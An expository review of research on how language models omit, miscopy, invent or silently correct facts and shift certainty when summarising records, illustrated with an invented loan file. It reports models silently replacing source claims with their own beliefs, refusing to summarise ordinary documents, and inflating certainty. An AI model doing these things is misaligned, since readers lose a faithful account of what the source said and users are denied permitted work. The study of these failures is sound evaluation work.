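Position affected how much attention each part of a call received. Nearly all summaries drew on every part, but they gave too much weight to the beginning. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues measured the difference in weight as follows:

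Distance = ½ × the sum of |share of the call − share of the summary| over all parts

The average distance for position was 0.161. A call divided into three equal parts would have this distance if the summary took 49% of its statements from the first part and about 25% from each of the others. Decisions and escalations tend to come later in a call. The need for a guarantor also comes last in the invented loan assessment.

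Repetition can carry information. A customer who describes the same problem three times is probably frustrated or feels ignored, and a summary that mentions the problem once loses that signal. A loan officer who repeats the same doubt in several parts of an assessment may also be showing how serious it is.

That signal is soft information, which other evidence suggests models handle poorly. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* compared model summaries of medical conversations with reference summaries and found that the models were poor at capturing personal, emotional and value-based information.

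### Omission rates in clinical notes

Doctors have checked model-written notes sentence by sentence, which measures omissions more directly than label types do. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from 25 mock primary care consultations. They ran each consultation through 18 different set-ups, producing 450 notes. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

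A missing sentence counted as an omission only if it was clinically relevant. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Measure | Omissions | Unsupported additions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,712 | 191 |
| Rate | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Major errors | 286 (16.7%) | 84 (44%) |
| Average per note | 3.8 | 0.4 |
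| Major errors per note | 0.64 | 0.19 |

The two percentage rates understate how much more common omissions were, because the transcripts were almost four times as long as the notes. There were nine times as many omissions as unsupported additions. The notes also had more than three times as many major omissions as major additions, although, as Asgari and colleagues stress, each unsupported addition was more likely to be major.

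Omission rates also depend on whether a study counts sentences or whole summaries. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) counted summaries in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. Of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, 47% omitted relevant clinical information and 42% contained unsupported additions. About half of all summaries can therefore have omissions even when the rate per sentence is only a few per cent.

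### The wording of the request

Changing the instructions had a large effect on the notes that Asgari and colleagues tested. Each row compares two set-ups on the same 25 consultations:

| Change to the set-up | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|
| New template and more detailed style rules | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Style rules and fixed headings for structured output | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |
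| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |

The style rules required GPT-4 to keep quantities in the note, list each medicine with its dose, state whether the patient had drug allergies and include important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever. An equivalent request for a loan summary would require the model to include every condition on the recommendation and state which income the officer had verified.

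Extracting the facts first made the notes worse, perhaps because any fact missing from the extracted list could not appear in the note. Major unsupported additions also rose from 4 to 25.

The improvements may be smaller in practice. Asgari and colleagues work at Tortus AI, which makes software for clinical notes, and they refined the prompts on the same 25 consultations they used to measure success. They would have needed new consultations to show that the final prompts worked more generally.

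Mayilvaghanan and colleagues saw smaller gains from a prompt written to correct the gaps they had found. Coverage rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points across nine models, and Claude 4 Sonnet gained the most, at 5.9 points. Most of the summaries became longer, which may explain part of the improvement. But GPT-4.1 gained 2.5 points with almost no change in length, and o4-mini gained 2.1 points while writing shorter summaries. Better instructions can therefore improve which facts a model selects.

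### Omissions that differ by gender

A model may also select different facts for different people. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested this with descriptions of 617 older people's care needs from the records of a London local authority. Rickman used Llama 3 to create a male and a female version of each description and discarded pairs that differed in anything but gendered words.

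Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were from 2024, and BART and T5 were older models included for comparison. Both versions in each pair contained the same facts, so any consistent difference between their summaries came from the model.

| Terms in the summaries | Gemma: women → men | Llama 3: women → men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 → 15,065 | 13,696 → 13,618 |
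| Mental health | 3,351 → 3,623 | 2,930 → 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 → 2,014 | 1,854 → 1,844 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. In one pair of Gemma's summaries, the man was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Gemma used the word "disabled" 18 times for men and only once for women.

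Part of the difference came from how the summaries began. Gemma more often opened women's summaries by describing the document, with phrases such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", which use up space without giving any details of those needs. The equivalent summary for a man would start with the needs themselves.

Men's summaries mentioned more conditions mainly because the models omitted conditions from women's summaries, not because they invented them for men. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary contained a term that the original did not.

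Social workers allocate care according to need, so these omissions could affect how much help a woman receives. Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed care decisions, and an in-person assessment might correct a misleading summary. The two small models differed even though they came out in the same year, so the result for Gemma is weak evidence about any other model. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found statistically significant but often small shifts by race and gender when three smaller open models summarised life-story interviews.

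For a loan summary, a bank could run the same test by changing only the applicant's gender and comparing which facts survive.

### When sources disagree

A loan file can contain conflicting accounts. The application and the bank statements may give different incomes, or a reviewer may reject the loan officer's view of the business. A summary that reports only one account omits the other and the fact that they conflict.

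Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, studied this problem with film reviews. In about 40% of the films in their dataset, critics directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. The researchers compared three procedures:

- **Direct combination:** the model receives all the reviews and merges them into one summary.
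- **Questions first:** the model answers questions about the reviews and writes the summary from its answers.
- **Separate calculation:** a model extracts each critic's verdict on seven aspects, a calculation finds the overall set of verdicts that conflicts least with the critics', and a model puts the result into words.

GPT-4.1 acted as a model judge, a language model that grades the output of another. It scored from 1 to 10 how clearly each summary preserved disagreements:

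| Model | Direct combination | Questions first | Separate calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | Not reported | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 2.66 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 1.95 | 6.42 |

The small Llama models did badly unless the calculation handled the disagreement. The Qwen models did well when they combined the reviews directly, but lost most of the contrast when they worked from questions. GPT-5 did better without the calculation. Whether minority views are lost therefore depends on the procedure as well as the model.

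Aghaebe and colleagues also checked the summaries of 50 films by hand. The Llama models often left out contested points and favoured the majority view, while GPT-5 explicitly separated majority and minority opinions. The researchers had chosen films for which the models' scores clearly differed, so this check does not show how often the models leave out minority views overall.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked models to summarise 1,000 responses from the public to each of two questions. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own opinion a minority view.

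A summary of 1,000 opinions should give less space to a view that few people hold. In a loan file, the number of documents that support a claim is a worse guide to what the summary should include. If three documents repeat the applicant's stated income and one bank statement contradicts it, the bank statement may be the most reliable source.

### Human summaries omit facts too

Every summary leaves things out, and readers often want it to. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, doctors noticed missing test results and medical history, but they often praised the summaries for filtering out unimportant parts of the calls. A model's omissions are a reason to prefer human summaries only if people leave out less or are better at choosing what to leave out.

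*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 discharge summaries that physicians at a Dutch hospital wrote in April 2025 with versions GPT-4o wrote from the same patients' records. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which summary GPT-4o had written.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
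| Completeness, median out of 5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness, median out of 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness, median out of 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Trusted by both raters | 85.3% | 95.5% |

GPT-4o's summaries were more concise but less complete than the physicians', so the total scores did not differ. Trust ratings suggest that the conciseness did not make up for the lower completeness. At least one clinician was unwilling to rely on about one in seven of GPT-4o's summaries, compared with one in 22 of the physicians'.

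The comparison may slightly overstate how much GPT-4o leaves out. GPT-4o had access to laboratory results and scans only if someone had mentioned them in the clinical notes, and the physicians may have remembered things that nobody had written down. Either gap would lower the completeness score even if GPT-4o had omitted nothing from its source record.

Other comparisons with human writers give mixed results. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored 4.16 for completeness and the model's scored 4.00. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a study in which model summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were comparable to medical experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of four omissions per human-written clinical note, close to the 3.8 in their own GPT-4 notes, although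 different reviewers counted the omissions in each.

Even if a model and a bank's loan officers omit facts equally often, their omissions could affect the bank differently. Officers have different habits, so the facts one officer tends to overlook are lost only from that officer's files. A bank that uses one model with one prompt may lose the same kind of fact from every file, as the stable rankings in the study by Trienes and colleagues suggest.

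### A test for harmful omission

A useful way to tell harmful omissions from harmless ones is to ask whether the missing fact would change how a reader understands a fact the summary keeps. Counting omissions does not make this distinction.

In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Llama 3.3 70B summarised interviews about possible symptoms, and experts found moderate omissions in only 0.8% of the reports they checked. Some of these summaries left out the clarification that an experience was within the normal range, so a reader could mistake it for a symptom.

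The same test works on the invented loan assessment. Suppose a summary reads, "Applicant seeks $24,000 to buy stock, has a verified income of $60,000 a year and made two late card payments in 2025. The officer recommends approval." It leaves out five facts:

| Missing fact | Retained fact that it affects | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified side income of about $8,000 | None | The verified income means the same without it |
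| Debt payments of $1,900 a month | Income of $60,000 | Debts already take 38% of it |
| Applicant blames a hospital stay | Two late payments | They may have been a temporary problem |
| Income may fall if the main customer leaves | Income of $60,000 | It may not last |
| Approval only with a guarantor | Recommendation to approve | It is conditional |

Only the side income passes. The other four give context for something in the summary, and a reader would have no reason to suspect they were missing. Summaries of company filings also lose context facts, and summaries of scientific papers lose the stated limits on their findings.

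The test can miss a fact that matters by itself. If the summary had said nothing about repayment, the late payments would not change the meaning of the amount, the purpose or the verified income, yet they could still be a reason to refuse the loan. A checker therefore also needs to ask whether the omission could change the lending decision, a question adapted from the one Asgari and colleagues put to their doctors.

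## Changed figures, invented details and silent corrections

Omissions leave gaps in a rewrite. Other errors put a false or unsupported statement in front of the reader. The model may copy a figure wrongly or attach it to the wrong thing, make a mistake in a calculation, present an inference as a recorded fact, fill a gap with a typical detail, or correct a statement that conflicts with what it learned in training. These invented examples show each kind:

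| Error | Source record | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Miscopied figure | Debt payments of $1,900 a month | Debt payments of $1,090 a month |
| Wrong person | The guarantor earns $85,000 | The applicant earns $85,000 |
| Wrong period | Sales of $12,000 in December | Sales of $12,000 a month |
| Wrong unit | Turnover of 240, in a table in thousands of dollars | Turnover of $240 |
| Wrong calculation | Debts of $1,900 a month, income of $60,000 a year | Debts take 32% of income |
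| Inference as fact | Two late card payments | The applicant has cash-flow problems |
| Typical detail | No loan term | Repayable over 36 months |
| Silent correction | The officer puts debts at 35% of income | Debts take 38% of income |

The silent correction to 38% is arithmetically right, because $1,900 a month comes to $22,800 a year. The rewrite is still unfaithful, because the officer may have recommended the loan because of the lower figure in the original, and the reader can no longer find that out.

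### Copying and calculation errors

The most detailed counts of wrong figures come from questions about company filings. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, collected 1,200 answers that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo had given to such questions. Three finance experts checked the answers claim by claim. They counted a claim as an error if the filing contradicted it or offered nothing to support it. The 4,847 claims fell into six types:

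| Type of claim | Example of an error | Share of claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated value | Revenue of $42.3 billion instead of $38.7 billion | 31.2% | 19.7% |
| Time | A fall in revenue placed in the wrong quarter | 18.7% | Not reported |
| Comparison | Growth of 15% instead of 8% | 16.8% | 22.1% |
| Attribute | The chief operating officer described as the chief financial officer | 14.3% | Not reported |
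| Calculated value | Gross margin of 62.4% instead of 58.1% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Regulation | A reference to a rule that the model invented | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Calculated values had the highest error rate, but stated values were more than twice as common. Multiplying the shares by the rates gives about 300 errors in stated values, 190 in calculated values and 180 in comparisons. Many comparisons, such as growth rates, also need a calculation, so copying and calculating seem to have caused similar numbers of errors.

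These rates are probably too high for a summary of a short loan assessment. The models were answering questions about long filings, so a search tool first had to find the relevant passages. In a separate test on earnings reports, GPT-4o made errors in 18.6% of its claims with an ordinary search tool and 11.3% with a better one, a reduction of about two-fifths with the same model. A bank can give a model the whole of a two-page assessment, but a file of several hundred pages may need the same kind of search. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

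Explanations for why a model miscopies a particular figure are mostly conjecture. Models have no built-in check against the record, which explains why such errors can happen, but not where. A model may confuse similar figures that are close together, such as the incomes of an applicant and a guarantor. Tables may also cause errors because software often converts them to plain text, which can separate a number from the headings that give its owner, period and unit. As indirect evidence of this, Guo and colleagues found that 23% of their system's citations to table cells pointed to the wrong place when they split filings into passages without preserving table structure.

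A calculation can go wrong at several points. If the model divides the annual debt payments by an income of $68,000 instead of the verified $60,000, it gets 34%. If it forgets to convert the monthly payments to annual ones, it gets 3%. It may also choose the right figures but make an arithmetic error. Current models make far fewer of these errors than GPT-3.5 did, and they can run code to do the calculation, but the result will still be wrong if the model uses the wrong income.

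An attempt to fix one wrong figure can introduce another. The FinGround system rewrites claims that fail its checks, and in one case it rewrote a statement that a company's operating margin had improved by 3.2 percentage points. The filing showed operating income of $12.1 billion on revenue of $52.3 billion, up from $10.8 billion on $49.1 billion. The margin had therefore risen from 22.0% to 23.1%, an improvement of 1.1 points, but the rewrite gave 1.2. Guo and colleagues call this a rounding error, although rounding both margins to one decimal place still gives 1.1. They found new errors in 4.1% of the 300 rewritten claims they examined.

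### Inferences and typical details

Even a reasonable inference is an error if the rewrite presents it as something the officer recorded. The loan studies contain several such errors, such as the "ample liquidity" that GPT-4o-mini inferred from an income of $3,700 a month. This happened partly because the prompts in those studies asked for analysis or persuasion. Models may also learn to mix facts with interpretation from financial writing in their training data that combines the two in the same sentence, but this is conjecture.

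When a model invents a typical detail, it is probably following patterns common to that type of document. Loan memos usually state a term, so a model that has learned this pattern may supply one when the record has none, and 36 months is a plausible choice. A template could make the problem worse, because a heading such as "Loan term" leaves a blank to fill. This too is conjecture, but allowing "not stated" as an answer in the template would be an easy precaution.

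A reviewer has to check the two errors differently. An inference is based on something in the record, so the reviewer can look at the two late payments and decide whether they justify the words "cash-flow problems". With an invented loan term, there is no such entry to look at, and the reviewer has to search the whole file to be sure that the term is missing.

### Light editing that changes the meaning

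A request to correct grammar seems to leave little room for these errors. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested this and other editing requests on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised the essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They used five instructions: improve the essay generally, make only necessary corrections, fix the grammar without changing the content, complete the essay, or expand it.

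They converted the texts into lists of numbers, as Wu and colleagues did with loan assessments, and measured how far each revision had moved the essay. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in varied directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the instruction allowed only minimal or grammatical changes. Requests to complete or expand an essay produced the largest shifts, which fits the idea that models add material of their own when they have more text to write.

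In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed a comparison. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. In the edited version, "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but America is still not ready, which no longer follows. The edit also removed "perhaps" and added that the transition would last until production costs fell. That detail may have come from elsewhere in the essay or from the expert's comments, so it is easier to excuse than the reversal. In a loan assessment, the same reversal would change "the borrower's assets do not exceed their debts" to "the borrower's debts do not exceed their assets".

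When told to make minimal edits to the essays, the models also used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. Extra adjectives matter in a loan file because many are judgements. A model that changes "income" to "stable income" adds a claim the officer may not have made.

Some of the experts' comments asked for better evidence or reasoning, so a model that followed them had a reason to go beyond grammar. But the comments can't explain everything, because the models' shifts in emotional wording were even larger without them. A more serious limitation is that distance between texts does not count altered facts, and an opinion essay gives a model more freedom than a list of debts. The study shows that an instruction to edit lightly does not guarantee a light edit, but it did not measure how often a model given that instruction would change a fact in a loan record.

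### Documents that contradict what a model has learned

Most tests of faithfulness use accurate source records. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied what happens when the record is wrong. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. Each document, 264 words long on average, presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. Only the claim differed within a pair. One document agreed with what models have generally learned, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other contradicted it.

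The claims came from three groups. The safety group had 386 pairs, on health and scientific misinformation and on prejudice against social groups. Another 248 pairs concerned plain facts and mathematics, such as the value of an integral. The remaining 306 concerned disputed questions in history, politics and science.

Zahraei and colleagues asked for a one-sentence summary of every document. A model judge, Qwen-2.5 32B, then sorted the summaries into eight categories. The loan examples in the table are invented, and all start from an officer's mistaken statement that debts are 35% of income.

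| Label | Behaviour | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Reports the claim unchanged | "Debts are 35% of income." |
| B2* | Reports the claim and adds a separate warning | "Debts are 35% of income. [Note: the figures in the file give 38%.]" |
| B3 | Weakens the claim | "The officer claims that debts are 35% of income." |
| B4 | Inserts a verdict | "The officer wrongly puts debts at 35% of income." |
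| B5 | Reports the claim, then corrects it | "Debts are 35% of income; however, the true figure is 38%." |
| B6 | Treats the document as fiction, satire or a hypothetical case | "In this hypothetical application, debts are 35% of income." |
| B7 | Refuses | "I can't summarise this document." |
| B8 | Replaces the claim without notice | "Debts are 38% of income." |

Only B1 and B2* count as faithful. The main measure is the difference between the two versions of the documents:

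FaithGap = faithfulness rate for agreeing claims − faithfulness rate for conflicting claims

A gap of zero means that a model reports both versions equally well. The pairing strengthens the design because a model that simply summarised badly would do so for both versions, and the errors would largely cancel. The judge's labels also seem reliable. On 100 summaries, the judge agreed with the majority of five human raters 99 times, and it always agreed with them on whether the summary was faithful.

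The researchers tested 22 models, some of them versions of the same model at different stages of training. Every one was less faithful to the conflicting claims:

| Model | Agreeing claims | Conflicting claims | FaithGap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 |
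| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 98.5% | 85.0% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 |

The gap averaged 30.7 points for the safety group, 16.8 for facts and mathematics, and −0.4 for disputed questions. Models therefore reported a contested political view about as accurately as its opposite, and altered claims mainly when they had learned a firm answer.

Larger models generally had larger gaps than smaller ones from the same family. Zahraei and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models encode stronger beliefs and detect more conflicts. Tulu-3 was an exception in their data after the first stage of training, when the gap was 4.2 points for its 70B version and 6.3 for its 8B version.

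### Visible and invisible failures

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest gap in the table, but most of its failures were easy to see. It refused to summarise 46.6% of the conflicting documents in the safety group and silently reversed only 1.3%. On facts and mathematics, its most common failure was reporting the claim and then correcting it, which happened in 23.4% of those summaries. GPT-4o had a smaller gap but silently reversed 14.5% of the conflicting claims in the safety group and 6.5% of those on facts and mathematics. GPT-4o could do more damage despite its smaller gap, because a bank would notice a refusal at once but might never notice a reversal.

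The problem persisted when the models were asked for an exact quotation. When they were told to extract the main conclusion in the document's own language, the gap fell to 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 6.0 for DeepSeek-V3 but rose to 45.4 for Claude. Extraction is a common task in lending, and the one where a reader would least expect a correction.

Asking a model to reason before summarising widened the gap for Llama 3.1 70B from 26.1 to 40.7 points but narrowed it for Tulu-3 70B from 31.4 to 26.5. Claude's summaries of both versions became much less faithful, often because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. Only 10.3% of its summaries of conflicting claims and 42.4% of its summaries of agreeing ones were faithful.

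The documents were unusual because they stated false claims with the authority of a large study, so the researchers also tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Between 37% and 46% of the plain summaries were unfaithful, but most of these weakened the claim. Across all 4,592 summaries, with and without prior reasoning, only two silently reversed the claim. Zahraei and colleagues treat these rates as a lower bound on the effect of conflicting beliefs. That seems wrong, because the posts had no accurate counterparts for comparison, and some of the errors might have appeared in summaries of accurate posts too.

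### Is alignment training the cause?

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions, give useful answers and avoid harm. This is often called alignment training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example answers. The model then learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other, through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Some developers add a final stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

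The gap grew most during DPO. For Tulu-3 70B, it was 4.2 points after SFT, 31.2 after DPO and 31.4 after the final stage. Silent reversals in the safety group rose from 6.2% to 46.9% during DPO, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

This pattern shows when the problem appeared, but the stages differ in both data and method. To test the role of safety data, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own versions of Llama 3.1 8B with and without the examples that a classifier had marked as safety-related. The table gives the resulting gaps in percentage points.

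| Training | Safety | Facts and mathematics | Disputed questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, safety data removed | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| SFT and DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| SFT and DPO, safety data removed | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data reduced the final gap for safety topics by about a fifth, from 40.4 to 32.9 points, but the gap for facts and mathematics grew. Even without the safety data, DPO more than doubled the overall gap. Safety training is therefore one cause, but it can't be the main cause of the overall effect unless the classifier missed a great many examples.

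A likely alternative explanation is that preference training rewards true statements in general. Zahraei and colleagues examined the Tulu-3 reward model, a program that scores answers according to people's preferences. It gave the answer that was faithful to the document a higher score in 97.4% of pairs on disputed questions, but in only 23.1% of pairs on simple factual errors. A model trained to get high scores from this program would learn to correct a document that says the Sun orbits the Earth. The explanation does not fit mathematics, where the program usually scored the faithful answer higher. A second comparison, using real summaries, found no significant preference on safety topics.

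The researchers also repeated DPO for Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the better answer was a faithful summary of a conflicting claim. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, which is good evidence that the choice of preferred answers affects faithfulness. They did not check whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable.

For lending, the results on facts and mathematics matter more than those on vaccines. Training gives a model no firm expectation about a particular shop's takings, and the results for disputed questions suggest that it would usually leave such a claim unchanged. The risk is probably greatest for statements it can compare with general knowledge, such as a percentage, the date of a law or the name of a well-known company's owner. The study did not test loan records, so this is an extrapolation.

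### Should a rewrite repeat a mistake?

Zahraei and colleagues argue that a model should keep a document's errors when the task is to report what the document contains. Someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the author wrote, and may be reading it to judge the author. If an officer miscalculated the debt ratio, a reviewer needs to see the mistake. The reviewer also needs to see any prejudiced remark about an applicant's nationality. Silently deleting the remark protects the reader from it but hides evidence of discrimination. Models can also be mistaken, as Claude's treatment of accurate documents showed, and a wrong correction is worse than none because the reader will attribute it to the officer.

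There is also a reasonable case for correcting errors in the source. Many readers will use the summary to decide about the loan, not to judge the officer. If it repeats that debts are 35% of income, they will rely on a wrong figure that the model could have detected. Repeating a false claim in clean, confident prose may also make it more persuasive than the original. Zahraei and colleagues accept part of this argument. They want models to intervene when a user asks for advice, such as whether to drink bleach, and they object only to changes that the reader cannot see.

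Repeating the claim and adding a separate note addresses most of both arguments. The reader learns what the officer wrote and why it may be wrong, and can check the file. Guo and colleagues' system treats conflicting figures in company filings similarly, using the figure from the most recent filing and flagging the conflict. The note has to stay separate from the officer's statement, or a later reader may think the officer wrote both.

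Models seldom add such a note unless asked. GPT-4o added one to 0.2% of its summaries of conflicting claims, Claude to 2.1% and Gemma-3 27B to 10.0%. An instruction to report only what the document states raised GPT-4o's faithfulness from 78.6% to 96.1% and Claude's from 66.7% to 75.5%, but four of the 15 models tested became less faithful. Gemma-3 12B fell from 86.7% to 80.1%, largely because the instruction also banned the model's own knowledge and opinions, so it stopped adding notes and started altering claims. A bank that wants notes should ask for them explicitly, although Zahraei and colleagues did not test such a prompt.

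Notes take up space in a short summary and can be wrong, and a reader who sees too many may stop reading them. For a loan file, these drawbacks seem less serious than a change the reader can't see, especially if the model adds notes only for figures that affect the decision.

### Current rates of unsupported additions

The best-known ongoing measure of unsupported additions in summaries is a leaderboard by Vectara, a company that sells AI search software. Its newer version uses a harder, private set of articles. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a description of the project, the set contains more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words. Each model summarises them, and Vectara's detection program, HHEM, compares every summary with its article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the program judges inconsistent with the article. It therefore includes summaries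 that add true statements from outside the article, but not those that only leave information out.

Vectara designed the new version of its test to challenge GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. According to DEV.co, the last update was in May 2026, too early to include rates for the leading models of late 2026. The test's articles are private, which makes it hard for developers to train their models for the test but also prevents a bank from checking how closely the articles resemble its own files.

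As with omissions, a rate per summary looks very different from a rate per claim. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported, and errors occur independently, then:

Share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of claims in a summary. With p at 1%, a summary of 5 claims has a 5% chance of containing an unsupported one, and a summary of 20 claims has an 18% chance. A model that writes longer summaries can therefore rank lower on the leaderboard even if its individual claims are just as reliable.

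The detection program also makes mistakes. When Guo and colleagues ran an early version of HHEM on their answers about company filings, it found 73.8% of the unsupported claims, and 78.9% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Vectara now uses a later version, so these figures may understate the current detector's accuracy. Still, a small difference between two models on the leaderboard could come from the detector's errors.

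The study of conflicting claims is more recent but narrower. In May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the central claim faithfully in 99.0% of its summaries when the claim agreed with what models had learned. The test covered one claim in each short document, and the judge ignored most other details, so a model could have invented the number of researchers in the study and still been scored as faithful.

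## How rewriting changes the certainty of a statement

A rewrite can mislead by dropping hedges, even if it copies every figure correctly and invents nothing. Suppose a loan officer writes, "According to the applicant, the stock appears to be worth about $30,000," and a model shortens this to "The stock is worth $30,000." The underwriter can no longer tell that the figure came from the applicant or that the officer had not confirmed it, and so has no reason to ask for a valuation.

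Hedges guide decisions in medicine too. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) point out in *Possible or Definite?* that a "possible" diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment. Similarity scores barely change when a figure is altered, and they also miss changes in certainty. Du, Lu and Qu scored rewritten clinical documents with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. Every set of rewrites scored around 82%, but the share of retained statements that kept their original certainty ranged from 34% to 63%.

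### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty distortion in texts that models had rephrased. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for each rewrite:

Change in certainty = c(rewrite) − c(source record)

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which this change is not zero.

Because c can't be observed directly, the researchers used GPT-5.4 mini to compare the two versions. They labelled the versions Text A and Text B, without identifying the original, and the model rated which sounded more certain on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It rated each pair twice, once in each order. If the two ratings favoured different versions, the researchers recorded no change.

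To check the judge, 129 people each rated 20 pairs from a set of 240. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The judge still matched the average human rating better than a typical individual did, with a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. It is a reasonable substitute for one human rater, but some readers would probably not notice many of the changes it records.

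In a trial with an earlier version of its instructions, the judge recognised 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. It also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, so the distortion rates probably include some false alarms.

### Results for single sentences

Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings in the role of a New York Times journalist and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed.

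| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the changes were slight. When the researchers counted only news rewrites that the judge called clearly more or clearly less certain, the rates fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. A slight change can still matter, for example when a rewrite drops the word "unverified".

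The judge found a change in 23.9% of the news texts that people wrote about the same findings. This is slightly more than half the lowest rate for a model, but the human writers had different instructions and may have known more about the research.

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both X-ray sentences and scientific findings. GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it on X-ray sentences, but did both about equally often on scientific findings. Llama also did both about equally often on scientific findings, but lowered certainty more often than it raised it on X-ray sentences.

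Tentative sentences have more room to become firmer than firm ones do, which could by itself produce some imbalance between strengthening and weakening. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of the least and most certain sentences. Four of the five models strengthened 50–75% of the least certain scientific findings but weakened only 20–50% of the most certain ones.

### Whole reports and the hedges inside them

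The rates were much lower for whole documents. Across 500 academic abstracts, 15–25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Across 800 X-ray reports, only 2–5% of sentences changed. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they have not validated this version of the judge against human ratings.

Du and colleagues found far more distortion in clinical documents. They asked GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to summarise 1,200 documents for clinicians and to rewrite them for patients. The documents contained 9,184 statements with a marked level of certainty. Of the statements they retained, the models kept the original level of certainty in 34–46%, turned 38–45% into definite claims and made 1–2% more tentative.

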